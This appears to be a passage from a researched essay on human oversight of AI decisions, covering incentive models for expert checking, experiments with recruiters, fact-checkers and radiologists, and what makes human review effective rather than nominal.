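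If the AI is useless, its score never changes her starting estimate. If that estimate lies between the two limits, she studies every application and is always right. She is also always right if the AI is perfect, because she follows it. Between these extremes, some scores are convincing but wrong, and she follows those too. Joint accuracy therefore falls from 100 percent as the AI improves and later rises back, forming a U-shaped curve.

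The table applies Dell'Acqua's formulas to a pool in which half the candidates are good. In the last column, effort makes the recruiter right only 90 percent of the time and lowers her payoff by 0.1. With these values, she chooses to study exactly the same applications.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Applications she doesn't study | Joint accuracy if effort is perfect | Joint accuracy if effort is 90% accurate |
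|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 65% | 10% | 98.6% | 89.6% |
| 75% | 40% | 96.0% | 90.0% |
| 87.5% | 74% | 96.3% | 93.7% |
| 94% | 88% | 97.8% | 96.6% |

If recruiters who make an effort are always right, replacing a useless AI with a fairly good one lowers accuracy by four percentage points. If they are right only 90 percent of the time, accuracy falls by at most about half a point, and almost any further improvement in the AI raises it. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that with imperfect effort the curve would be shaped like a J instead of a U. The left arm of the U is high because he assumes that a recruiter with no useful help never makes a mistake, so the AI can't improve her work.

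The same assumption supports his second theorem, that people with an unwarranted distrust of algorithms make better decisions when using them. Such distrust makes a recruiter work harder, and in this model hard work always produces the right answer. In the checking formula, q is 1 and f is 0. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this excludes the case where a recruiter overrides an AI that is more accurate than she is.

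The recruiter herself loses nothing when joint accuracy falls. With perfect effort, her payoff after subtracting the burden of her work rises from 0.80 in the first row of the table to 0.95 in the last. The employer is worse off only if it cares more about accuracy, relative to her effort, than she does. Dell'Acqua's result therefore supports the view that an employer shouldn't judge an AI by its accuracy alone when staff can choose how hard to work. It doesn't show that hospitals or companies should generally prefer a worse AI.

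### Paying experts to check

An employer could try to give experts a larger stake by paying a bonus for every correct final decision. If we assume for simplicity that f is 0, checking raises the chance of a correct decision by pq, so the bonus has to be at least c/(pq). At a 2 percent error rate, the radiologist's bonus would be 20/0.016 = $1,250. At 0.1 percent it would be $25,000. To get $20 of effort per case, the hospital would have to pay this bonus on nearly every case, because nearly every report would be correct whether she checked or not.

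As an AI becomes more reliable, it costs more to motivate people to oversee it, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. An article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a rational organisation might respond. The organisation could delay adopting a better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

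Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more general versions of the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Their first theorem covers linear payment schemes, such as a fixed bonus for each correct output, and risk-neutral workers, who care only about their average pay. To sustain any given level of effort, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate, so halving p doubles the minimum pay. Their second theorem covers every scheme that depends only on the accuracy of the final outputs, including random spot checks and bonuses for overall accuracy. Pay must still rise without bound as p approaches zero, but the minimum they prove grows more slowly. For a risk-neutral worker, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so each halving of p adds a fixed amount.

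These results depend on assumptions that an employer might be able to avoid, including that pay is never negative. Suppose the hospital paid $25 a case and fined the radiologist $1,250 for every wrong report. If the AI's error rate were 2 percent, she would expect to pay $5 a case in fines if she checked, and the remaining $20 would just cover her effort. But at an error rate of 0.1 percent the fine would have to be $25,000, and insurance against such fines would remove much of her reason to check.

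The proof of the second theorem also requires a single payment rule that keeps the worker checking at every AI error rate. If the hospital knows the error rate, it can adjust the rule. At 2 percent, a bonus of $14,000 for each batch of 250 reports without an error would make checking worthwhile, at an average cost of only about $21 a report. At lower error rates it could use larger batches. But it would have to verify every report in the batch, and a radiologist who checked all 250 would still earn no bonus about 63 percent of the time. Few people would accept such a contract. The theorems are best read as showing that ordinary performance pay becomes a very poor tool as AI improves. (Yin and colleagues' own remedy is to reward workers for catching seeded errors, known mistakes placed on purpose among the AI's outputs.)

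AI can also make careful work more expensive by making adequate work easier. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who always succeeds if he works hard and only sometimes if he doesn't. Suppose hard work takes effort equivalent to 30 in pay, easy work takes effort equivalent to 20, and easy work succeeds 80 percent of the time. The employer must pay at least 50 for success to make hard work worthwhile, because the worker puts in 10 more effort to raise his chance of being paid by 20 percentage points. If AI reduces the effort to 25 for hard work and 5 for easy work, both become easier, but the difference between them grows to 20 and the required payment doubles to 100. The employer may then settle for easy work at low pay. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar effect in finance, where better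 AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, and so raises what firms must pay for effort.

Stronger incentives can also make people check too much. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces much over-reliance on AI to badly designed incentives, but it also reports that bonuses for independent thought can make people rely less on an AI that is demonstrably better than they are. In the checking formula, such a bonus might raise both q and f. An employer that rewards disagreeing with the AI will get more disagreement, including in cases where the AI was right.

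### Giving experts authority

An employer can also motivate an expert by letting her make the final decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who must give that authority to either a person or an AI. Each may discover which option is best, and the person is more likely to do so the more effort she makes.

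Suppose a hiring manager's tastes differ somewhat from her company's. The company values her favourite candidate at 0.9 and its own favourite at 1, while she values its favourite at 0.5 and her own at 1. The AI identifies the company's favourite in 80 percent of searches. If the AI has authority, the manager's work matters only in the other 20 percent. If her effort subtracts half the square of her chance of success from what she gains, she works just hard enough to find her favourite 20 percent of the time. If she has authority, she gains from her work even when the AI succeeds, because she can choose her favourite over the AI's recommendation, so she works hard enough to find her favourite 60 percent of the time. The company gets 0.86 on average when she has authority and 0.84 when the AI does.

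Her effort still falls as the AI improves, whoever has authority. If the AI succeeds in 95 percent of searches, the company gets about 0.95 by letting it decide and 0.92 by letting her decide. Athey and colleagues conclude that a nearly perfect AI should have the authority, and they call this "replacement AI". For weaker systems, they conclude that an employer may prefer an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or one biased towards options the human dislikes, because the human will work harder to avoid relying on it. In the example with the 80 percent AI, the company would do best with no AI, getting 0.90. As in Dell'Acqua's model, this is partly because a person working alone in the example can succeed every time. A hospital that chose an inferior tool to keep its staff alert would be exposing patients to avoidable errors, which would be hard to justify to a patient harmed by one of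 those errors.

The manager works harder when she has authority because she can use it to get what she wants. In this model, authority would not change her effort if she and the company wanted exactly the same candidate. A radiologist mostly wants what her patient wants, a correct diagnosis, so the model gives little reason to expect that having the final say will make her more careful. It may still make her more careful for a reason outside the model, such as a stronger sense of responsibility for the result.

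### What the models leave out

The self-interested radiologist in these examples skips a check worth $62 because only $3.10 of the benefit is hers. Many doctors would be insulted by this description, but the formula can include conscience by giving some weight to other people's losses. At a 2 percent error rate, she will check if she counts each dollar lost by the patient or the hospital as 29 cents of her own, so a moderate concern for others is enough. At 1.5 percent, she has to count it as 93 cents. A radiologist with a conscience can therefore keep checking for longer as the AI improves, but she has to be nearly impartial to keep checking for as long as she should.

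Professional conscience doesn't always depend on such calculations. A radiologist may refuse to sign anything she hasn't read because she regards her signature as a promise. Her reason to read the scan doesn't weaken as errors become rarer, so she keeps checking when a self-interested colleague would stop. She would also keep checking at an error rate of 0.1 percent, where the formula implies that her checking does harm. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative asserts that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That may be true, but it can't be established with a model whose workers care only about pay and effort. Yin and colleagues model workers this way, and Fahn and colleagues mention intrinsic motivation only as one reason why a worker might supply minimal effort.

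Pride and enjoyment can make checking less of a burden. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans starts from the observation that workers sometimes give unpaid time to tasks they enjoy. A radiologist who enjoys diagnosis may study a difficult scan for longer than she is paid to. But the AI may have taken over the part she enjoyed. Confirming a long run of correct drafts gives her little to be proud of, so she may need more outside encouragement to check the AI's drafts than she needed to read scans herself.

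In the models, experts recalculate whenever p changes. Real experts respond more slowly out of habit, and may not notice the change. A radiologist who spent twenty years reading every scan in full may continue long after it has stopped being worth the effort. A colleague who has spent two years approving correct drafts may keep approving drafts after a new scanner has made the tool less accurate.

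Unlike conscience, fatigue makes a radiologist check less. At a 10 percent error rate, even the self-interested radiologist checks at the start of her shift, when a check is worth $35.50 to her and takes effort she values at $20. If tiredness has doubled that effort to $40 by five in the morning, she stops, even though the AI's error rate hasn't changed. Tiredness probably lowers q as well, so any checks she still makes catch fewer errors. A conscientious doctor may keep checking for longer, but *Flow-by-Flow* notes that even motivated supervisors have limited capacity.

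## What experiments show about experts' effort and deference

If the models are right, people will look less closely at their cases as an AI improves. Experimenters can test this by measuring how long people spend on each case, or how much of the evidence they open, and comparing them with participants who work without the AI. Many studies instead count how often people accept wrong advice, which is a measure of deference but not a good measure of effort. Who takes part also matters, because a professional recruiter has habits and a reputation that a member of the public answering questions online may lack.

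### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelancing platform at an average of about $40 an hour. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only whether the applicant's mathematical ability was high enough. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew the right answer for every applicant. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

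Dell'Acqua divided the recruiters at random into four groups. One worked without AI, and the others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always. The two imperfect AIs were older prediction algorithms that software engineers had written for a study published in 2020. The "perfect" AI simply reported the right answer. Recruiters read a description of their AI's accuracy before they started. They judged four applications alone and eight more with whatever help their group received, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the other 32 applications, which they judged without feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 162.

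Recruiters had to click to reveal each part of an application, so he could record how much they opened and how long they took. They also stated how confident they were in each decision. He scored each decision on a ten-point scale from confidently wrong to confidently right. The table adds his estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without AI.

| AI | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Ten-point score | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
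|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua's best-known finding is that recruiters did worse with an AI that was 85 percent accurate than with one that was 75 percent accurate. The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point, and a gap at least that large would appear about half the time by chance if the two AIs had the same effect (p = 0.52). The gap is clearer on the ten-point score, which also reflects how confident recruiters said they were (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics he adjusts for). The evidence that the more accurate AI led to worse decisions therefore depends largely on recruiters' stated confidence.

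The evidence on time is much stronger. Recruiters spent 11 seconds less on each application with the 85 percent AI than with the 75 percent one, a reduction of nearly 40 percent. But they spent about as long as recruiters who had no AI, and the difference of 1.4 seconds is within the margin of error. The weaker AI changed people's behaviour by making them slow down. None of the AI groups differed significantly from the group without AI in number of clicks, so there is no sign that recruiters with a good AI opened less of the evidence. They may have thought less about it, since part of their 19 seconds presumably went on reading the recommendation. Still, "falling asleep at the wheel" overstates what these figures show.

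#### The popular version and Collins's objection

The experiment became widely known through Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a passage in which Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The comparison with no AI is wrong. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI made the right decision about two percentage points more often than those without AI, although the difference is too small to rule out chance. Mollick also writes that they did not improve over time, but their accuracy rose from about 73 percent in the first half of the 32 applications to about 76 percent in the second, much as the other recruiters' did.

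Collins's reading of the accuracy figures matches the table above, but he draws a different conclusion from them. If the recruiters had always followed the better AI, they would have been right 85 percent of the time, but their own input lowered the figure to 74 percent. He thinks people should not make simple predictions of this kind at all, and that trying to keep them attentive is a mistake.

The table allows a rough estimate of what the recruiters did to the better AI's recommendations. In every 100 applications, about 85 recommendations were right and 15 were wrong. Recruiters followed 74 of the 100 and made 74 right decisions. Both figures can be true only if they corrected about 8 of the wrong recommendations and overturned about 18 of the right ones. They caught half of the AI's errors, which is respectable, but they introduced more than twice as many errors as they removed. If they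 kept correcting and overturning at the same rates, the AI would have to be wrong in about 29 percent of cases before their involvement improved accuracy. (The same sum for the weaker AI implies that recruiters corrected nearly all of its errors. That is hard to believe of people who are right 72 percent of the time on their own, so the 53 percent in the table may be too low.)

Recruiters with the perfect AI had read that it was right more than 99 percent of the time, but they still overruled it on 15 percent of applications and took almost as long as people working alone, so it is even harder to say that they had stopped paying attention. The perfect AI raised accuracy by 17 percentage points among less experienced recruiters and by 11 among more experienced ones. With the 75 percent AI, experienced recruiters gained about 3 points and the others almost nothing. Dell'Acqua concludes that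 experienced recruiters think for themselves more often, which helps with a weak AI and hurts with a perfect one. This is plausible, but the groups are small and the estimates for them overlap.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions said the better AI performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one performed "well" and made "some" mistakes. Recruiters may have responded to this wording rather than to the accuracy percentages. He is more optimistic that the results on time and effort would replicate.

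Collins's proposal to remove the recruiters suits this task better than most hiring. Recruiters here predicted a test score from a few facts on a screen, and engineers had built the algorithms from the same survey. A recruiter who has spoken to the applicant, or who knows the team, may have useful information to add. But Collins is right that the pattern is common. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that adds new studies as they appear, finds that people and AI together did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. That is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance which of the two is better.

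### Fact-checkers who looked less and still overruled the AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a larger experiment, run in July 2024 with 1,501 members of the public in the United States. Each participant judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Each statement came with an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, a leading model then but long since overtaken. The researchers calibrated its estimates, so that about 80 percent of the statements it rated 80 percent likely to be true were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each right answer, and more accurate probability estimates gave them a better chance of winning a $20 prize. They learned the right answer after every statement.

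Their effort fell as the AI became more confident. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain that it was true than when it rated the statement a toss-up. In September 2024, the researchers ran a second stage with 2,000 new participants, who judged some statements with the AI's estimate and some without it. This makes it possible to compare people's effort with what it would have been without the AI:

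| | Without the AI's estimate | With the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per statement | 48.3 | 44.6 |
| Used an outside source (by their own report) | 69% | 63% |
| Clicked the search link | 42% | 37% |

People put in less effort, both spending less time and consulting less evidence. The effect was largest when the AI put the probability above 75 percent, where they spent 7 seconds less and used outside sources 11 percentage points less often. When the AI was unsure, the difference in time was about a second. The lost effort did little harm to accuracy. The researchers estimate that participants' own evidence pointed to the right answer only 0.1 percentage points less often on average, and 2.7 points less often where the AI was confident that a statement was false.

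Many participants who put in less effort because the AI was confident still did not accept its answer. In the first stage, participants were right 73.5 percent of the time and the AI alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time, but they did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When it rated a statement 50 percent likely, they were right 62 percent of the time, because they could look things up. When its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they did worse than if they had followed it. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it put the chance at 95 percent. He found this puzzling, since following it would have saved them work.

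#### How both can happen at once

A person decides how hard to look for her own evidence, and then how much weight to give it against the AI's estimate. She can search less without changing that weight.

Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and the AI rates a statement 80 percent likely to be true, which is odds of 4 to 1. Because the AI seems fairly sure, a participant only glances at the first search result. What she reads there would, on its own, make the statement 25 percent likely to be true, or odds of 1 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she should multiply the odds, which gives 4 to 3, or 57 percent, and answer "true".

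Agarwal and colleagues estimated that participants gave too much weight to their own evidence and too little to the AI's assessment. On average, they acted as if they raised the odds from their own evidence to the power of 1.6 and the AI's odds to the power of 0.8, when a power of 1 would have been about right for each. In the example, she searched less because of the AI, yet this weighting lets the result of her brief search outweigh the AI's assessment. The probability falls to 34 percent, and she answers "false".

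The main reason was participants' overconfidence in their own evidence. When they said that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29 percent of the time, and those who had not consulted an outside source were especially miscalibrated. The researchers estimate that correcting overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's tendency to give the AI too little weight would raise it by 0.1.

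The two findings are therefore compatible, and the recruiters may have behaved similarly. They spent less time with the better AI than with the weaker one, but overturned many of the better AI's correct recommendations. People can give an AI too little weight on average and still show automation bias. The recruiters who overturned about 18 correct recommendations in every 100 applications also accepted about half of the wrong ones.

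### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure about

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to design a form of selective automation, in which the AI decides some statements alone and people decide the others. For each level of AI confidence, they compared how often the AI was right alone with how often people were right when they could see its estimate, and gave the decision to whichever did better. The AI decides if its estimate is below 33 percent or above 69 percent. Otherwise, a person decides after seeing the estimate.

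They tested this policy against several alternatives in the second stage:

| Who decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with the estimate | 74.9% |

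Selective automation beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points because people decided the cases on which the AI was unsure. Showing them the estimate for those cases added only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Selective automation also saved more than half of their time, because they no longer saw many of the statements.

Dell'Acqua suggested that an employer might want a less accurate AI to keep people working. In the fact-checking experiment, hiding or blurring the AI's estimates would not have helped, because the value of their information outweighed the loss of effort. Agarwal and colleagues accept that doing so could help in tasks where people's effort responds more strongly to the AI.

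The August 2026 version of the paper also estimates what would happen with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With web search, the model's accuracy was about 86.4 percent. If people made every decision with its estimates in front of them, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0 percent. Under the best policy, people would still decide about 14 percent of statements, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. These are calculations, not results from a new experiment, and they assume that people would respond to an 80 percent estimate from the new model exactly as they did to one from the old model.

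The policy itself relies on a related assumption, that a person's accuracy on a statement depends only on the probability the AI gives. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) objects that this assumption typically fails when the person and the AI draw on overlapping information, as they would if both relied on the same article. Agarwal and colleagues concede the point, but their predictions for all five policies they tested with people came within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people working without the AI's estimate, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI is confident about are also somewhat easier for people.

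Applying the same thresholds in medicine would be a more serious problem, because the policy treats all errors as equally bad and no one checks the cases the AI decides. If the AI rates a statement 75 percent likely, it decides alone and is wrong one time in four. That error rate may be acceptable for a claim about a football club's history, but no hospital would accept it as a reason to leave a scan with a possible bleed unread by a doctor. A hospital would need thresholds that reflect the harm from each kind of error, which would probably leave many more cases to people.

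### Radiologists who gained nothing on average

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a comparable study with professional radiologists. The study began several years ago, so its AI tool is old. According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reanalyses the data, 227 radiologists assessed 324 chest X-rays across three versions of the experiment. In the first version, 159 of them read 60 cases each, 15 under each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether they saw the AI's prediction and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

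The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate. The AI's predictions made no difference to their accuracy on average, although the AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them, Moehring told Krass. The radiologists did take the AI into account, since their assessments moved towards its predictions. They became more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly when it was confident that a patient did not have the condition. This gain was offset by cases where the AI was uncertain, in which they were less accurate than they were without it.

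The researchers trace this to two mistakes, one of which is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues report that radiologists acted as if they raised the odds from their own reading to the power of 0.87 and the AI's odds to the power of 0.26. In the earlier example, where the AI's estimate is 80 percent and the person's own evidence suggests 25 percent, these figures give 36 percent. That is almost the same wrong answer as the fact-checker's 34 percent, but the fact-checker overrated her own evidence, while the radiologist judged hers about right and largely discounted the AI's.

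The second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they could see. Suppose half of patients with a certain history have pneumonia, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises a radiologist's estimate to 70 percent. The AI has analysed the same shadow and also gives 70 percent. If she counts its prediction as new evidence, her estimate rises to 84 percent, but it should stay at 70 percent because she has already taken the shadow into account.

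Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Similarly, in the fact-checking experiment, the AI's estimate added almost nothing to what people could do alone on the cases left to them. The case for caution about assistance is stronger in radiology, because experts did worse with help from an uncertain AI than without it.

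The contrast between the two groups may reflect professional training. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that radiologists learn how good they are but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it. Two experiments can't establish this, especially as they also differ in the task, the AI and the information people had. But the contrast gives hospitals a reason not to assume that their specialists will make the mistakes seen in an online study.

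### Accepting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), a study from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, reports the opposite finding, that people accept AI answers far too readily. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberate thought. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that tempt people into quick but wrong answers. According to Orland, in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time.

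These figures show that people often deferred to wrong answers, but they don't by themselves show how much less people thought. The puzzles are designed so that many people get them wrong unaided, and someone who reaches the tempting wrong answer alone will naturally agree with an AI that gives it. Measuring surrender requires knowing how many of the people who agreed with a wrong answer would have answered correctly without the AI, or how much less time and thought they put in.

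The findings may be significant for anyone who manages people, as Wharton Executive Education (2026) says, but puzzles of this kind require no professional knowledge, and participants have little at stake if they are wrong. The recruiters and radiologists in the earlier experiments could compare the AI's output with their own knowledge, and on average they gave the AI too little weight. Whether people defer too much or too little seems to depend on whether they already have a view when they see the AI's answer.

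### Evidence of less effort and evidence of deference

The experiments support different conclusions about effort, partly because they measured different things.

| Experiment | Participants | What it measured | Less effort than without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dell’Acqua | Professional recruiters | Time, evidence opened, agreement | No clear change |
| Agarwal and colleagues, fact-checking | Members of the public | Time, searches, weight given to the AI | Yes, most when the AI was confident |
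| Agarwal and colleagues, radiology | Professional radiologists | Accuracy, weight given to the AI | Not shown by these measures |
| Shaw and Nave | Puzzle solvers | Agreement with wrong answers | Not shown by this measure |

The clearest evidence that people put in less effort with an AI than they would alone comes from members of the public. Among professionals, the best evidence is that recruiters spent less time on their task when the AI was good than when it was mediocre. That fits the theory, but an employer deciding whether to introduce an AI needs to know whether recruiters spend less time with an AI than without one, and the experiment found no clear difference.

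The experiments also did not test the error rates at which the theory predicts the most trouble. The recruiters' imperfect AIs were wrong in 15 or 25 percent of cases, and the fact-checkers' AI in 27 percent. In the previous section's worked example, the radiologist stopped checking too early when the tool's error rate was between about 1.5 and 6 percent. An experiment in that range would need to be far larger. With a 2 percent error rate, a recruiter judging 32 applications would usually see one wrong recommendation or none, and a group of 40 recruiters would see about 26 in total.

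A short session also gives people little time to form habits. Recruiters worked for about an hour, and the median fact-checker finished in 44 minutes. In a hospital, a radiologist may see correct results from an AI for months before she changes how she reads scans.

#### Radiologists over two years

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses data from more than 100,000 scans to follow nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system gradually introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first, radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots that the tool flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12 percent. Some continued to reject half of its flags, while others accepted nearly all. When the tool found no clot, radiologists agreed 97 percent of the time.

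The increase in agreement could mean that radiologists were checking less, or that they had learned that the tool was usually right and had stopped giving it too little weight. The other measurements are mildly reassuring. Diagnostic speed and patient mortality did not change, although each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled. But mortality is a poor measure of checking, because a missed clot does not always kill and many other things affect survival. To find out whether the radiologists still looked for themselves, the hospital would need to know what they did on the scans where the tool was wrong.

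## When human review is real and when it is only nominal

When an AI tool reads a scan correctly, the patient gets the right report whether or not the radiologist looks at the images. Her review protects patients only when the tool is wrong. A review is therefore nominal unless the reviewer would probably have noticed and changed the result if the AI had been wrong. A hospital can't observe what the radiologist would have done for a scan that the tool read correctly, but it can work out what she would need to catch and correct an error.

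### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or the consequences. She needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough to see that something is going wrong and how to fix it. She needs self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which a radiologist at the end of a double shift may lack. And she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. In their view, the first three conditions also make her morally responsible for the outcome.

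The definition leaves out competence because competence works through the other conditions, by helping a person understand the situation and use her power well. When experts may be losing their skills, it is clearer to list competence separately.

Gaube and colleagues say a reviewer must have the relevant signs, notice them and interpret them correctly. A radiologist might not have them all if an earlier scan is stored in another hospital's system, and she might miss a warning if the software shows it in small grey type. She might also misinterpret a confidence score of 70 percent as reassuring when the tool usually scores correct findings above 95 percent.

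Even a skilled and well-informed reviewer can run out of time. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists had a sample solution and 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

The effects of these conditions multiply. Suppose the night radiologist opens the images for 90 percent of drafts. When she opens the images for a draft that is wrong, she sees the error 80 percent of the time. She corrects only 90 percent of the errors she sees, because each correction requires a phone call and a form. The hospital's system keeps 95 percent of her corrections. The share of the tool's errors that end up corrected is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 62 percent. No single figure looks alarming, but nearly four in ten errors still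 reach a patient. If any of the four figures were zero, no errors would end up corrected, however high the others were.

The radiologist has a 62 percent chance of correcting an error, so she passes a test that requires only that she "probably" correct it. But a hospital may want a much higher figure for something as dangerous as a bleed, which is why Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. The figure also depends on the kind of error. A radiologist who catches a report filed under the wrong patient's name may still miss a faint bleed, so the hospital should apply the test to the kinds of errors its tool makes.

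A reviewer who rejected every output would pass the counterfactual test, but an effective reviewer must also leave correct outputs alone. Langer, Baum and Schlicker use signal detection theory in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* to separate a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones) from her response bias (how ready she is to object). Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may change only their response bias, so that they catch more of the AI's errors but also overturn more of its correct outputs.

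### What an override rate can show

Suppose an AI is right 99 percent of the time and a radiologist agrees with it 99 percent of the time. A critic might call her a rubber stamp, and the hospital might reply that she disagrees exactly as often as she should. Neither can know from these figures. If each case has two possible answers, 10,000 cases include 100 AI errors and 100 overrides, but the overrides may fall on very different cases:

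| Wrong outputs she overrules | Correct outputs she overrules | Errors that remain | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 70 | 30 | 60 | 99.4% |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 99 | 198 | 98.0% |

In the top row she is a perfect check on the AI, while in the bottom row she does no better than if she had chosen which cases to overrule at random. She improves on the AI only if more than half of her overrides are right.

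That is harder than it sounds, because to reach even the second row she must leave 99.7 percent of the AI's 9,900 correct outputs unchanged. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises a similar doubt about how often doctors who diagnose 80 percent of cases correctly could tell whether an AI that diagnoses 90 percent correctly is right or wrong. If their errors are independent of the AI's, a doctor working alone would disagree with it in 26 of 100 cases and be right in only 8 of those. Here too, a disagreement is a better reason to investigate than to overrule the AI.

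A low override rate is more informative if the hospital also knows how often the AI is wrong. The radiologist in Nina Kottler's example, who accepts 99 results in 100 from a tool that is only 95 percent accurate, must have missed at least four-fifths of its errors. A high override rate, however, doesn't show that she is catching errors. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overruled the better AI on about a quarter of applications and made its results worse. A low rate can also mislead when the sample is small, because a perfect reviewer who saw 50 outputs from the AI that is 99 percent accurate would have nothing to correct about 60 percent of the time.

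To find out which row of the table it is in, the hospital has to establish the right answer for some of the reports she overruled and some she accepted. The accepted ones take more work. In the second row, 30 errors remain among 9,900 accepted reports, so an audit of 300 would find about one. (Seeded errors can make this cheaper.)

### A careful reviewer who cannot overrule

A caseworker who reviews an AI's recommendations to suspend benefits may read every file, find a mistake and record an objection. Her review still changes nothing if the system stops the payment overnight and nobody reads what she wrote. Sterz and colleagues call a choice like hers a "pseudo-option". Their examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores whatever the reviewer does.

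They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and many reviewers have only the unattractive kind. Suppose the caseworker can reverse a suspension, but has to write a report each time and will miss her monthly target if she writes more than five. She formally has full authority, but whether her review is effective depends on whether she would reverse a sixth wrong suspension. A manager's assurance that staff can always overrule the AI therefore doesn't show that her review is effective. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a duty to report overrides may discourage them among people who doubt that they can explain them well.

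A lack of power may also affect how people see their own part in the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These self-reports don't show how closely participants paid attention. Still, a caseworker who has learned that her objections change nothing has little reason to keep reading files.

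Her review can be effective even if she can't change the decision herself, provided someone else acts on it. If a supervisor reads her objections before the payment stops, and usually accepts the good ones, together they can correct the AI's errors. Gaube and colleagues recommend spreading oversight across several people in some settings, though in a hiring example they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers. It is therefore better to apply the counterfactual test to the whole arrangement and ask whether anyone would have noticed the error and changed the result in time.

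### Doctors who sign insurance denials in batches

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the US health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. Cigna had listed tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it would pay for each. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches. The system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is more than a decade old and much simpler than a modern AI system. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that it is an "algorithm". But the doctors had the same job as anyone who approves a machine's output before it takes effect.

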